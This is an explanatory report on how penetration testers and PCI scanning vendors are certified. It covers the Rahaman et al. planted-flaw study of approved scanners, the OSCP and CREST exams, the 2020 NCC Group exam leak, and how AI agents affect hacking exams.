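The Cyber Scheme's *Guardians of the Galaxy…*, an account of an early trial, suggests that interviews matter. Some of the 26 applicants had left relevant experience off the form, and others had exaggerated the depth of theirs. Applicants did not understand the process well, and assessors would normally have sent back 40% of the forms. The Cyber Scheme has since published a model answer, *Completed application form* (2024), which should help applicants who undersell themselves but may also help those who exaggerate.

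The assessors in the trial also found it hard to agree on grades. They first put 14 applicants at Chartered level and 12 at Principal. After a panel discussion, there were 18 Chartered, 4 Principal and 4 rejections, so at least 8 of the 26 results had changed. The Council then confirmed 15 Chartered and 4 Principal titles and left 7 cases open. The Cyber Scheme took this as a sign that the profession might need another grade. The line between the existing grades may equally have been unclear, and the trial was too small to tell which explanation is right. Nobody checked whether the people with higher grades found more weaknesses.

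There is little public evidence of how testers reacted to the titles, and most of it comes from organisations that sell exams or CHECK tests. Cradduck approves of the titles because they make testers accountable to an independent body as well as to their employer. The Council paid for Team Leaders' applications, but not their exams. Registration was still uncommon in the wider profession when ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* put the Council's register at 550 people across all its specialisms.

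The main confusion has been over renewal. When testers asked how often they would have to retake the technical exam, the UK Cyber Security Council answered in June 2025, in its *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025), that title holders must have a valid exam certificate at all times and renew it every three years. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* adds that they must complete 75 hours of professional development over the same period. Yet five months later, Cradduck told testers that an exam pass valid when they applied would cover them for three years even if it expired in the meantime, though he admitted that there was "still some grey area".

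## How are PCI scanning vendors tested, and what do approved scanners miss?

Before approving a scanning vendor, and every year afterwards, the PCI Council tests its skill by having it scan a laboratory set up for the purpose. Neither CREST nor the NCSC now sets penetration-testing companies a comparable test. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a web shop with security flaws and hired approved vendors to scan it, as an ordinary shopkeeper would. Every vendor certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

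### The quarterly scan

Firms that store, process or transmit card data must follow the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under requirement 11.3.2 of version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed*, they must have an ASV scan their systems from the outside at least once every three months. The firm must fix any weakness that prevents a pass, and the vendor rescans to confirm the repair. Firms can meet some PCI DSS requirements with their own methods, but not this one.

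A scan passes if the report contains no weakness ranked medium or high, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024). The ranking generally follows CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10, and a weakness that scores 4.0 or more must be fixed. Some faults fail a scan whatever their score. In the version of the scanning rules that Rahaman and colleagues used, these included a database open to the internet and a supplier's default password left unchanged.

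Suppose a pottery sells through its own website. In March, its scanning vendor reports outdated server software with a score of 7.5 and a minor setting with a score of 2.6. The pottery updates the software, the vendor scans again, and the pottery passes even if it leaves the minor setting unchanged. It sends the vendor's attestation to its bank and repeats the process in June.

For most online shops, this scan is the main outside check on whether they follow PCI DSS. The card brands generally reserve on-site audits for firms with more than a million transactions a year, and smaller firms assess themselves with a questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues examined the most comprehensive merchant questionnaire of the time. Of its 340 questions, 271 concerned the firm's policies or what its applications could do, which no outsider could verify automatically. A scanner could check only 31 of the other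 69. A merchant could therefore pass every scan even if about nine-tenths of its answers were false.

PCI DSS also requires penetration tests for some firms, depending on which questionnaire applies to them, as CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements* explains. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the Council's training and qualification programmes, none of which is for penetration testers. So the Council tests the companies that scan but leaves merchants to judge penetration testers for themselves. CREST's technical assessments leave the same gap. The Council approves only the scanning service named on its list, but many ASVs also sell penetration tests, and a merchant might assume that the Council has approved those as well.

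### How a vendor gets and keeps its approval

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), version 3.0, divides approval into four parts: the company, its employees, its scanning service and the public listing. The Council's current web pages give the same outline, but vendors should check deadlines against the version now in force.

The company checks resemble CREST's. An applicant must be a legal entity, have suitable insurance, disclose any allegations of fraud or crime, describe its experience and name two clients from the past year as references. The rules on independence are more specific than CREST's. A vendor may not scan a firm it controls or has invested in. If the client uses a firewall or other security product made by the vendor, the vendor must say so in a document attached to the report. If the vendor recommends its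 own product as a fix, it must mention alternatives. These rules protect better against a vendor that invents problems to sell solutions than against one that overlooks problems to keep a client.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) Qualification* requires each vendor to have at least two qualified employees. Each needs three years' experience in security, including a year of scanning or penetration testing, and either a recognised security certificate or two further years of experience. They take a five-hour online course on the payment industry, the scanning rules and how to read a report, then a closed-book, multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 75%. They must requalify every year with a shorter, remote exam that has no invigilator. The course is sensible preparation for running a scanner, but the exam does not test whether the scanner works.

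Independent laboratories appointed by the Council run the lab scan test, and each vendor pays a fee per test. The laboratory assesses the "ASV scan solution", the Council's term for the software together with the procedures that employees follow to run it, interpret the results and write the report. In principle, the test therefore covers the vendor's judgement as well as its tools. The yearly retest also checks whether the vendor can identify newly publicised weaknesses, which should keep the test from becoming outdated, as the British government's old assault course apparently did. A vendor that significantly changes its scanning service between tests must tell the Council, which may require a new test.

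Laboratories run the test without disclosing technical details to the Council, and the Council says it cannot reverse their technical findings. A vendor can appeal only if it failed for reasons outside its control, such as a breakdown at the laboratory. This makes it hard for a vendor to overturn a failing result by disputing it.

It also leaves merchants with very little information. Test results count as the Council's confidential information, so a vendor may not freely publish its own, and the Council does not seem to publish the pass mark or vendors' detection rates. A vendor that finds nearly everything in the laboratory looks the same on the list as one that barely passes.

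Vendors have to requalify by a fixed date each year, and the consequences of failing the test follow a timetable. If a vendor's date is 1 March and it has not passed, on 31 March the Council marks its entry on the list in red and puts the vendor into "remediation", a period for correcting the problem. The vendor can normally go on scanning clients during remediation, so the pottery could get a valid certificate in April from a vendor that had failed its most recent test, and would know only if it noticed the red entry. On 30 May the Council removes the vendor from the list. If the vendor passes by 29 June, it can return without a new application.

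The Council can also revoke approval without first allowing a period of remediation. Grounds include poor service, cheating in an exam and giving the Council misleading information. A vendor that loses approval for such a reason must wait six months before reapplying.

Between tests, the Council has some ways to learn how vendors treat real clients. Vendors must keep scan results and working papers for three years and hand them over on request, and the Council may audit a vendor or visit its offices at the vendor's expense. Renewal also depends on satisfactory feedback from clients. This feedback helps identify vendors that answer emails late or send confusing reports, but it is a poor guide to missed weaknesses, because clients do not know about them and a strict vendor may well annoy more clients than a lax one.

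The Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) scheme was still running at the end of 2025, when the PCI Security Standards Council counted ASV training and the ASV list among its programmes. According to the Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors*, approval indicates only that a vendor has met the requirements to perform the scans, and the Council does not endorse the vendor or its practices.

### The planted-flaw study

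Rahaman and colleagues built their shop on OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and gave it a catalogue, customer accounts and a checkout with a dummy payment system. They planted 35 flaws. Six concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping card security codes, and no external scan could detect them. An ASV could detect the other 29. As the researchers read the Council's rules, a merchant had to fix 26 of those 29 to pass.

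In April 2019 the Council's list held 97 approved vendors. The researchers picked six that looked reputable and affordable, then dropped two that would not quote a price. They added two unlisted companies that sold PCI scans. To all the vendors, the researchers appeared to be an ordinary customer writing from the shop's own email address.

Each vendor first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what that vendor required for a pass, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the vendor certified the shop. Some vendors forbid customers from publishing comparisons, so the study identifies vendors only by number.

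| Vendor | On the Council's list? | Price | Flaws found at first (of 29) | Flaws left once certified | Left although the vendor had found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

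Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's scanning engine. One company charged six times as much as the other for the same results. Scanner 3's item-by-item results add up to 26 remaining flaws, one more than the study's printed total.

Scanner 2 did best, finding 21 of the 29 flaws (72%) in its first scan. The researchers then made every repair it required. The scanner had missed that the shop's web page for managing its database needed no password, but one of the repairs removed this flaw by closing the page to the internet.

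Scanner 2 also raised a false alarm. When it sent the shop a made-up parameter, the page came back slightly different, and the scanner reported that an attacker could inject commands into the database. The page had changed only because the shop stored the page's address so that customers could switch currency. The researchers had to change this harmless code to get their certificate.

Scanner 2, the strictest vendor in the study, certified the shop with seven flaws remaining. Customers could still log in over an unencrypted connection. The shop accepted short passwords, allowed unlimited guesses, and displayed crash reports that might help an attacker. An attacker could plant code in the page where customers edit their profiles. The customer and administrator login pages both allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. The database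 behind those pages held full card numbers without encryption, one of the flaws that external scans cannot detect. A competent attacker could probably have stolen card numbers from the shop.

### Flaws the vendors missed and flaws they let pass

Most of the flaws the approved vendors missed were in the shop application. Of the 29 flaws, 21 were in the network settings and server software, and the approved vendors found between 16 and 19 of these. The other eight were in the application, where Scanner 2 found two and the others found none.

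This is roughly what one would expect of automated scanning. A mistake in one shop's login page isn't in any library of known flaws, so the scanner has to find it by trial and error. Scanner 2 sent the shop about 64,000 requests, while the engine behind Scanners 1 and 4 sent about 147,000 over more than three hours but found fewer flaws.

The researchers then ran four general-purpose website scanners on the seven flaws that Scanner 2 had missed. Two were commercial products from the companies behind Scanners 2 and 5, and they found none of the seven. Of the two free tools, w3af detected the unencrypted connection, while ZAP found the SQL injection in the customer login but missed the one in the administrator login. It would be a little harsh to blame the approved vendors alone, because the best-known tools of 2019 also missed most of these flaws. But according to the study's summary of the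 Council's rules, ASVs had to find SQL injection and similar flaws "automatically/manually", so a vendor could have asked a person to look. Scanner 5 charged $250 a year, or about $60 for each quarterly scan, which would not have paid for much of a person's time.

Vendors also found some flaws and let them pass, which technical limits do not explain. The researchers had left the shop's database reachable from the internet, an automatic failure under the Council's rules. All six vendors noticed, but only Scanners 2 and 5 refused to certify the shop until the researchers closed the database off. The other four rated the problem low, or listed it for information only, and passed the shop.

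Some vendors mostly missed flaws, while others detected flaws but didn't require repairs. Scanner 2 demanded a repair for nearly everything it detected, and it had missed all seven of the flaws that remained. Scanner 5 let three detected flaws pass, but by the researchers' count the rules required a repair for only one of them, so its main problem was also missed flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 let seven detected flaws pass, and five of those should have meant failure. One was a security certificate issued for a different website; browsers rely on certificates to tell a real shop from an impostor. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that five of the six vendors broke the Council's scanning rules by ignoring flaws they had detected.

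A scheme owner can catch flaws that a vendor reported but wrongly passed much more easily than flaws that the vendor missed. The vendor's report lists an open database while the vendor's attestation records that the shop passed, so anyone who reads both can see the mistake without scanning anything. The Council can demand three years of such reports, and the merchant's bank may already have them. A missed flaw does not appear in the report, and the NCSC faces the same difficulty when it reviews CHECK reports.

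The study covered only four of 97 approved vendors, which used three scanning engines between them. The researchers chose vendors that looked good, so the average approved vendor may have been worse. Scanners 1 and 2 ran on free trials, although the researchers say the trials offered the same features as the paid service. The researchers also chose the flaws to cover the rules rather than to match what real shops get wrong, so Scanner 2's detection rate of 72% on the test shop doesn't mean it would find 72% of the flaws in the pottery's shop. The scans took place in 2019, and the products have probably changed a good deal since.

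The table is stronger evidence that approved vendors varied widely than that approval works. The best approved vendor left seven flaws and the worst left eighteen, and merchants could not tell from the Council's list which was which. They could not learn this from the study either, because Rahaman and colleagues had to withhold the names. The two unapproved vendors left the most flaws, but the researchers decline to conclude from so few vendors that approval works. Scanner 6, which was unapproved, found as many flaws as Scanner 5, which was approved, and most of the apparent advantage in detection comes from one very weak unapproved vendor and one strong approved one.

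### Flaws on live websites

If scanners miss this much, shops that have passed a scan should still have flaws. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They drew 810 from popular sites in ten categories, such as shopping and health, and 393 from the top and bottom of a list of the million most visited sites. Because they could not attack real shops as they had attacked their own, they wrote a scanner that ran 17 of the 29 tests with as few requests as possible.

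The researchers' tool found at least one flaw on 1,135 of the sites (94%). On 1,031 (86%), at least one flaw was serious enough that the site should not have been certified. Less popular sites did worse on some basic security measures. Twenty-seven of the 105 sites from the bottom of the list had a database port open to the internet, compared with none of the 288 from the top. The researchers checked the tool's results by hand on 100 sites and found only one false alarm.

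The 86% depends heavily on one test, which found that 760 sites loaded scripts from another company's server without a check for tampering. An attacker who altered such a script could steal card details as customers typed them, but it is debatable whether the flaw should fail a scan. The researchers worked out its severity score themselves, and only one of their six vendors had reported it on the test shop. At least 43% of the sites would have failed without this test, because 520 sites had two or more disqualifying flaws.

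The larger weakness is that the researchers did not know whether any particular site had passed a scan. They thought it reasonable to assume that most had, because banks require evidence of compliance from merchants. But in 2019, merchants that had outsourced all handling of card data could fill in a short questionnaire called SAQ A, which, according to CompliancePoint, did not require the quarterly ASV scan until version 4.0 of PCI DSS. The 1,203 sites could therefore include shops that sent customers to a payment company's page and never needed a scan. Nobody has reported how many did.

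Even where a site had passed, the vendor may not have been at fault. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that banks may not have looked closely at merchants' reports. A site can also change the day after a scan and stay that way until the next scan three months later. The survey is good evidence that many sites taking cards fell short of PCI DSS in 2019, but much weaker evidence about scanning vendors than the test-shop experiment, in which the researchers saw every report.

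### The Council's response and later changes

The researchers sent their paper to the Council in May 2019 and discussed it with an experienced staff member. The paper gives only their account of the reply. The Council passed the findings on to the companies that run the lab scan test. It said stopping vendors from gaming the test was a priority, and that its measures included constantly updating the laboratory and changing the tasks. It also said it routinely warned vendors or removed them from the list in response to client feedback.

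The Council partly defended the vendors, saying that scanners have to be careful with live shops because an aggressive test could corrupt orders or take the site down, and some weaknesses are hard to find without aggressive tests. The researchers had run into the same problem in their own survey. But caution can explain only some of the misses on the test shop, where the vendors sent tens of thousands of requests, and it can't explain why a vendor would find an open database and still pass the shop.

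The Council also told the researchers that the laboratory leaves out weaknesses with a severity score below 4, which is consistent with the pass mark for merchants. This does not explain the results either, because the researchers scored all seven flaws that Scanner 2 missed above 4, and the two SQL injections at 9.8.

The Council said that card brands and banks needed an efficient, automatic way to inspect compliance reports. In saying so, it came close to admitting that many reports got little scrutiny. Software that flagged any report that listed an open database but still gave a pass would have caught four of the six vendors in the study.

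The main rule change since then came in version 4 of PCI DSS, which extended the quarterly scan to online merchants that use SAQ A. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* explains that criminals were breaching these merchants "at alarming rates". The merchants' own sites may never touch a card number, but an attacker who controls such a site can redirect customers to a fake payment page. More small shops now depend on the quality of ASV scans. The Council has also moved from version 3.1 of its scanning rules, which the study used, to version 4.0, so a new study would have to work out again which flaws mean failure.

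Repeating the experiment would be fairly easy. Rahaman and colleagues published the code of the test shop and offered to discuss the vendors' identities with researchers who agreed not to print them. Their scanning fees came to $1,198.

### Why an approved vendor might certify a flawed shop

All four approved vendors in the study were on the Council's list, so each must have passed a lab scan test. Yet they did much worse on an ordinary job. The possible explanations below are mostly conjecture, because the evidence doesn't show which are correct.

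The laboratory test may be less demanding. If most of its planted weaknesses are in networks and servers, a vendor could miss every flaw in a shop's own code and still pass. This explanation fits the study, in which the approved vendors found most of the network and server flaws. Outsiders cannot confirm it because the Council keeps the contents of the test confidential.

Vendors may also try harder in the laboratory because they know they are being tested, for instance by choosing the most thorough settings. According to Rahaman and colleagues, the scans of the test shop ran automatically, with no involvement from the vendors' staff. Yet the 2017 agreement between the Council and its vendors requires a qualified employee to supervise all aspects of every client's scan. An employee may have supervised remotely. If not, the laboratory tested the software together with the vendor's staff, but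 the client received only the software.

A vendor might also have learned the test. The researchers warn that vendors who face the same laboratory every year would gradually learn which weaknesses it contains and could prepare only for those. The Council says it changes the laboratory to prevent this, and nobody has shown that any vendor prepared this way.

The most troubling possibility is that vendors profit from being lenient. The merchant chooses the vendor, pays for the scan, and needs a pass to show its bank. Rahaman and colleagues argue that a vendor might make more money from a less strict scanner, because clients who keep failing would take their business elsewhere. Suppose the pottery's vendor fails it for six weaknesses that would cost £800 in a developer's time to repair. Another vendor on the Council's list offers a scan for less, has a reputation for passing people, and issues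 a certificate that the bank would accept just as readily.

The pottery's owner could switch vendors in good faith. Strict vendors are sometimes wrong, as Scanner 2 was about the currency button, and a potter cannot tell a vendor that finds real problems from one that is fussy. A breach would hurt the pottery, and a card brand might then fine it for failing to comply with PCI DSS, but the breach may never happen and the bank wants the certificate this quarter.

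The study's results are compatible with this argument but do not establish it. Scanners 1 and 4 passed a shop that they had good grounds to fail, as a vendor anxious to please its clients would, but they might equally have misrated the flaws or written their software to an older version of the rules. Prices do not help much in choosing between these explanations, because the most expensive vendor was more lenient than the cheapest approved one, while the second most expensive was the strictest of all. The researchers did not interview vendors or merchants, and they offer the point about incentives as intuition. Better evidence of this pressure would be a record showing that merchants who fail a scan often move to another vendor, and usually to one that fails fewer clients.

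Rahaman and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic, because one body controls the list. Merchants can reward a lenient vendor only while the Council keeps that vendor on the list. The Council could offset the pressure by making leniency riskier for a vendor than losing a client, but it would first have to find out which vendors are lenient. An announced laboratory test is badly suited to this, because no client is waiting for a pass and the vendor has every reason to be strict. The Council would learn more by ordering scans of a flawed shop without telling the vendor who was asking, as the researchers did.

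## What does passing the OSCP or a CREST exam show?

Anyone who passes the OSCP has broken into at least four of six practice machines within a day, working alone, and has described each attack well enough for someone else to repeat it. CREST's exams are shorter, and its most senior one also tests scoping and report writing. None of these exams measures what share of the existing weaknesses a candidate finds. In the practical exams, a candidate typically earns the marks for a machine by finding one way in, however many other weaknesses it has.

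### How the OSCP works

OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026) sets out the current rules. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines on a private network. Three are standalone machines worth 20 points each, half for getting in as an ordinary user and half for gaining an administrator's powers. The other three form a small company network run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, and are worth 10, 10 and 20 points. For this part, OffSec gives candidates a working username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen an employee's login. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

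A candidate who takes over the whole Active Directory network (40 points) and gets into each of the three stand-alone machines as an ordinary user (30 points) passes with exactly 70, without becoming administrator on any stand-alone machine. Another candidate who takes complete control of all three stand-alone machines but makes no progress on Active Directory scores 60 and fails, though a single Active Directory machine would have been enough to pass.

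Candidates prove each success by opening a text file on the machine they attacked. They must take a screenshot showing the file's contents and the machine's address, and submit the contents through a control panel that doesn't show whether they are correct. OffSec gives no points for a machine if the screenshot is missing, and it will not accept one later. A candidate with 80 points who forgot the screenshots for one stand-alone machine would drop to 60 and fail.

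After the attack, candidates have another 24 hours to upload a report listing every step, command and result. The report earns no separate points, but candidates who write a poor one can lose some or all of their points for the machines. In its advice on preparing for the exam, OffSec gives documenting findings a weight of 33%, compared with 12% for identifying vulnerabilities. The second figure is surprisingly low, since clients pay mainly for finding weaknesses, but some of that work presumably comes under other headings, such as Active Directory.

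OffSec bans commercial tools, mass vulnerability scanners such as Nessus, and programs that exploit weaknesses automatically in the OSCP exam. Candidates may use Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, on only one machine of their choice, but they may use simpler network-mapping tools throughout. OffSec supervises every exam remotely and has kept much the same format for its newer exam in AI red teaming.

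Since 1 November 2024, everyone who passes the OSCP exam has received two certificates. The OSCP is valid for life, while the OSCP+ expires after three years, according to OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP Plus*. On the same date, OffSec abolished the bonus of up to 10 points that candidates could earn before the exam, so every point now comes from the exam.

A buyer who sees "OSCP" on a tester's CV should therefore ask when the tester earned it. The plus sign in "OSCP+" at least shows that the holder has met OffSec's requirements recently. But in FrostGuardSec's *On the updates OSCP certification*, a tester who has passed a harder OffSec exam objects that someone with three years' experience would gain more from a different certificate than from paying $799 to renew this one. That may well be right, and if many good testers agree, buyers should not treat a lapsed plus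 sign as strong evidence against a tester.

### The CREST ladder

CREST examines testers at three levels and recommends, but does not require, a certain number of hours of relevant experience before attempting each.

| Exam | Suggested experience | What candidates do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP+ | None required | Attack six machines in 23¾ hours, then write a report | 70% |
| CREST Practitioner | 2,500 hours | Answer 120 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours | 60% |
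| CREST Registered | 6,000 hours | Complete practical tasks in 2½ hours | 60% in both infrastructure and web applications |
| CREST Certified (Infrastructure) | 10,000 hours | Sit a 1-hour multiple-choice test, a 2-hour written scenario and a 3-hour practical | Two-thirds in each part |

All three CREST certificates last three years. The period starts on the day of the exam for the Practitioner level (CREST's FAQs for the Practitioner exam) and the Registered level (CREST's *CRT FAQs*). CREST's *Assessors Panel* (2022) gives the same three-year period for the Certified level.

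Candidates for the Registered exam must already hold the Practitioner certificate. Most of their tasks end in a "trophy", a piece of text they can read only after a successful attack. In CREST's sample questions, finding a named computer and identifying its domain earns 2 marks, breaking into a machine at a given address earns 5, and escaping from a locked-down desktop to find a hidden file earns 10. With 160 marks in 150 minutes, a candidate has about nine minutes for a 10-mark task.

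CREST supplies a licensed copy of Nessus, the scanner that OffSec forbids. One part of the Registered exam asks candidates to find and exploit weaknesses that a scanner would typically identify. The exam therefore tests how well candidates use a scanner, whereas OSCP candidates have to work without one.

The Certified level has no prerequisite, and testers can specialise in infrastructure or web applications. In the infrastructure exam's written scenario, candidates answer long questions on scoping a job, assessing the risk of their findings and writing them up, and may have to show that they know the relevant law. Human assessors mark this part, while software marks the practical. Clients complained to Knowles and colleagues mostly about scoping and reports, so the scenario probably addresses their concerns more closely than any other part of these exams.

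In 2024 CREST redesigned its Certified exams. Candidates used to take the practical in hotels at a few locations, with their own laptops and tools. They now take it at one of over 1,000 test centres, on a machine that CREST provides, although they can upload files beforehand. The hands-on test has shrunk from three and a half hours to three, while the syllabus has grown. The new exam is easier to get to and treats candidates more equally. It is also less like the job, because professional testers normally use tools that they have spent years building up and know well.

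Under CREST's *Certification Equivalency Recognition Programme*, someone who has passed the OSCP in the past three years and holds CREST's Practitioner certificate can obtain Registered status for £100 without sitting the Registered exam. Registered status obtained this way does not count towards CHECK or the UK's professional titles, so a tester who wants either must take CREST's own practical exam.

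### Practical exams and multiple choice

One of CREST's sample Practitioner questions is which part of a web request a tester would modify for an attack called HTTP request smuggling. The answer is "Content-Length". A student could memorize that without knowing how to carry out the attack, but in a practical exam they would have to make it work.

Guessing also helps in a multiple-choice exam, whereas a candidate can't guess the contents of a trophy file. Each of the published sample questions has five options, and CREST doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. If the real questions also have five options, a candidate who knows 60 of the 120 answers and guesses the rest can expect to get another 12 right, for a total of 72, which is the pass mark.

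OffSec's founder, Mati Aharoni, made a similar case when the company first agreed a partnership with CREST. Datacentre Solutions' *CREST signs new partnership with Offensive Security* quotes him as saying that many security certifications had been poor at demonstrating real-world skills. Aharoni was selling a practical exam, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

The main objection to a practical exam is that it covers very little. CREST can ask about databases, network equipment, cryptography and the law in a single two-hour paper, while an OSCP candidate meets six machines and may never need half of what a working tester has to know. With so few tasks, the result also depends a lot on luck. For example, if two testers can both take over the whole Active Directory network and neither earns partial points on the three stand-alone machines, each needs to take full control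 of two of those machines to pass. If the stronger tester has a 70% chance on each machine and the weaker has a 50% chance, the stronger passes 78% of the time and the weaker 50%. A weaker tester who sits the exam twice has a 75% chance of passing at least once, and a client who sees the certificate would not normally know that it took two attempts.

These numbers are invented, and real candidates can earn partial points, but any exam with so few tasks will have this problem to some degree. CREST addresses this by using multiple choice for breadth and a practical for depth. This seems right, because the alternative is a much longer practical, and the OSCP already takes a whole day.

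OffSec lets candidates use attacks that others have published, provided they link to them in the report. Another objection is therefore that candidates can succeed by copying, but professional testers constantly use published attacks, and a good part of their job is choosing the right one and getting it to work on an unfamiliar machine. An exam that required candidates to write their own attacks would test a rarer skill that most clients never need.

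### How an exam differs from a paid job

CREST's *TOP TIPS CCT Practical exam* (2024) says that the Certified practical takes place "in an artificial environment and within specified time constraints". The time limit is probably the less serious of the two limitations, since paid jobs have deadlines too. A bigger difference from paid work is that exam candidates know every target has a way in.

An OSCP candidate who has spent four hours on a machine without success knows that they have overlooked something, so they keep looking or come back to it later. A tester working on an accountancy firm's mail server doesn't know whether there is anything to find. They have to decide when to move on, then explain to the client what they tried and how much confidence to have in the result. None of these exams seems to include a machine with no exploitable flaw, though one would be easy to add, so none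 tests whether a candidate can conclude for good reasons that there is nothing to find.

The scoring also rewards depth over coverage. If a practice machine has five separate weaknesses that would each let an attacker in, a candidate who finds one gets the same points as a candidate who finds all five. Looking for the other four would be a mistake, because it would use up time needed to attack other machines. A paid tester who reported only one of the five would have a detection rate of 20%, and the client would repair that weakness and remain exposed to the rest. Some people may pass the OSCP because they are good at ignoring everything except the quickest route, a habit they would have to unlearn for ordinary client work.

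Damage also matters much less in an exam than in a real test. OffSec lets candidates restore machines to their original state 24 times, and will reset that allowance once. A tester who crashes a client's live system can't undo the damage so easily, which is partly why the Bank of England insists on certified staff for CBEST.

Hands-on exams hardly test two parts of a paid job, agreeing the scope with a client and judging how serious each flaw is. OffSec and CREST decide which machines are in scope, so candidates don't have to ask a client what worries them or argue that a forgotten server should be included. The points for each machine are also fixed, so candidates don't have to judge severity. On a paid job, a tester has to tell the client whether a weak password on a test database matters more than an unpatched public website, which depends on what the database holds and what it connects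 to. Among these exams, only CREST's written scenario requires candidates to work through this kind of judgement at length.

The OSCP tests whether candidates can write a report that lets a technically competent reader reproduce the attack. This is valuable because clients have complained of reports that gave them no way to check a repair. OffSec's documentation rules don't cover explaining the problem to a finance director who must pay for the fix, so a new OSCP holder might write an excellent technical appendix but open the report with a page that the director can't use.

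Defenders of the exams could fairly reply that nobody claims a pass makes someone a complete tester. Employers can teach report writing and supervise a junior's first few jobs, but it is much harder to supervise somebody who cannot break into anything. On this view the certificate sets a minimum, and does so reasonably well, because a person who passed without cheating can carry out an attack from start to finish. It is a poor basis for choosing between two people who have both passed. A buyer would learn more about coverage by asking each of them how they decide they have tested a system enough.

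### The 2020 exam leak

All of this assumes that candidates haven't seen the exam in advance. In August 2020, somebody posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, many with NCC Group's branding. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, they included a folder of "cheatsheets" and CREST multiple-choice questions with answers. One file of notes offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

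CREST first said that most of the material was a member's internal training documents, with a small amount of exam content that CREST no longer used. NCC Group said the files were a mix of its own old training material and documents unrelated to the company. CREST then appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry, and the NCSC was also involved.

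Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* is the fullest press account. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and had NCC Group's training material reviewed. Of about 400 files, 25 gave cause for concern. These related to the infrastructure and web application exams at the Certified level and included "brain dumps", in which candidates write down everything they can remember as soon as they leave the exam. Between 2012 and 2014, an NCC Group employee broke CREST's rules by improperly discussing the exams, and another person broke them by making notes based on those discussions. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer. The breaches fell short of CREST's threshold for expulsion, so it imposed new security and process requirements on the company.

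Nobody established who posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*. The lack of evidence that any candidate gained an unfair advantage is only limited reassurance, because if a handful of candidates had read the notes and passed, their results might have looked like those of well-prepared people, especially at a large testing company that trains its staff carefully. Outsiders cannot check how CREST looked for an advantage, because it did not publish the investigator's full report. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize for the security industry, mocked CREST for this in *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail*.

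CREST handled its conflicts of interest unevenly. The chair of its British arm was a director at NCC Group and stood aside from the investigation. But the panel that considered the investigator's findings and made recommendations consisted of people from other member companies, which competed with NCC Group and trained candidates for the same exams. CREST's president, Ian Glover, presented this as judgement by NCC Group's peers.

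CREST updated the affected exams as a precaution. It also promised members clearer guidance on acceptable training, and began asking them for declarations about their training material as part of accreditation. Updating the exams was probably the most useful of these measures, because it makes old notes useless even if people are dishonest. A declaration mainly gives CREST grounds to punish a company it later catches.

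A buyer can infer little from the leak about anyone's current certificate. A Certified pass from 2014 would have expired in 2017, and CREST has since redesigned the exam. But the leak shows that hacking exams, like the PCI Council's laboratory test, could lose their value if candidates learn the tasks beforehand. Examiners are tempted to reuse a good task because it takes a long time to build.

### AI agents and hacking exams

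A candidate in 2026 may not need leaked notes if an AI agent can solve the machines. Nobody seems to have published a result for an agent sitting the OSCP. The closest evidence comes from Hack The Box, a website where people practise on deliberately vulnerable machines. As in the OSCP, they usually get in as an ordinary user first and then try to become administrator. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses how long the fastest competitor took to solve each of 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The times fell by about 16% a year, or more than three-quarters over the whole period, and dropped further at every level of difficulty after large language models (LLMs) arrived. The decline began before LLMs, so better tools and more practice must account for some of it.

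*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance generally struggled with hacking tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. An agent called ARTEMIS did about as well as the strongest human professionals in a real-world penetration test (Lin et al., 2026, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

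ARTEMIS had two weaknesses that would hardly matter in the OSCP. It raised more false alarms than people did, but an exam candidate can discard a wrong guess and try again until the proof file appears. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, but OSCP candidates have to collect their proof by typing commands. An exam with text commands, targets that are certain to be vulnerable and a clear sign of success is close to ideal for an agent. Models have also improved since ARTEMIS was tested, so the best current agents can probably solve many OSCP-style machines.

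OffSec banned chatbots from its exams within months of ChatGPT's release, as ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported. The ban now covers every OffSec exam except OSEE, its exam in advanced exploit development, and also applies while candidates write their OSCP+ reports. The company argues that asking a chatbot is like getting help from another person, that it shares confidential exam content with a third party, and that candidates would rely on the AI instead of applying what they had learned.

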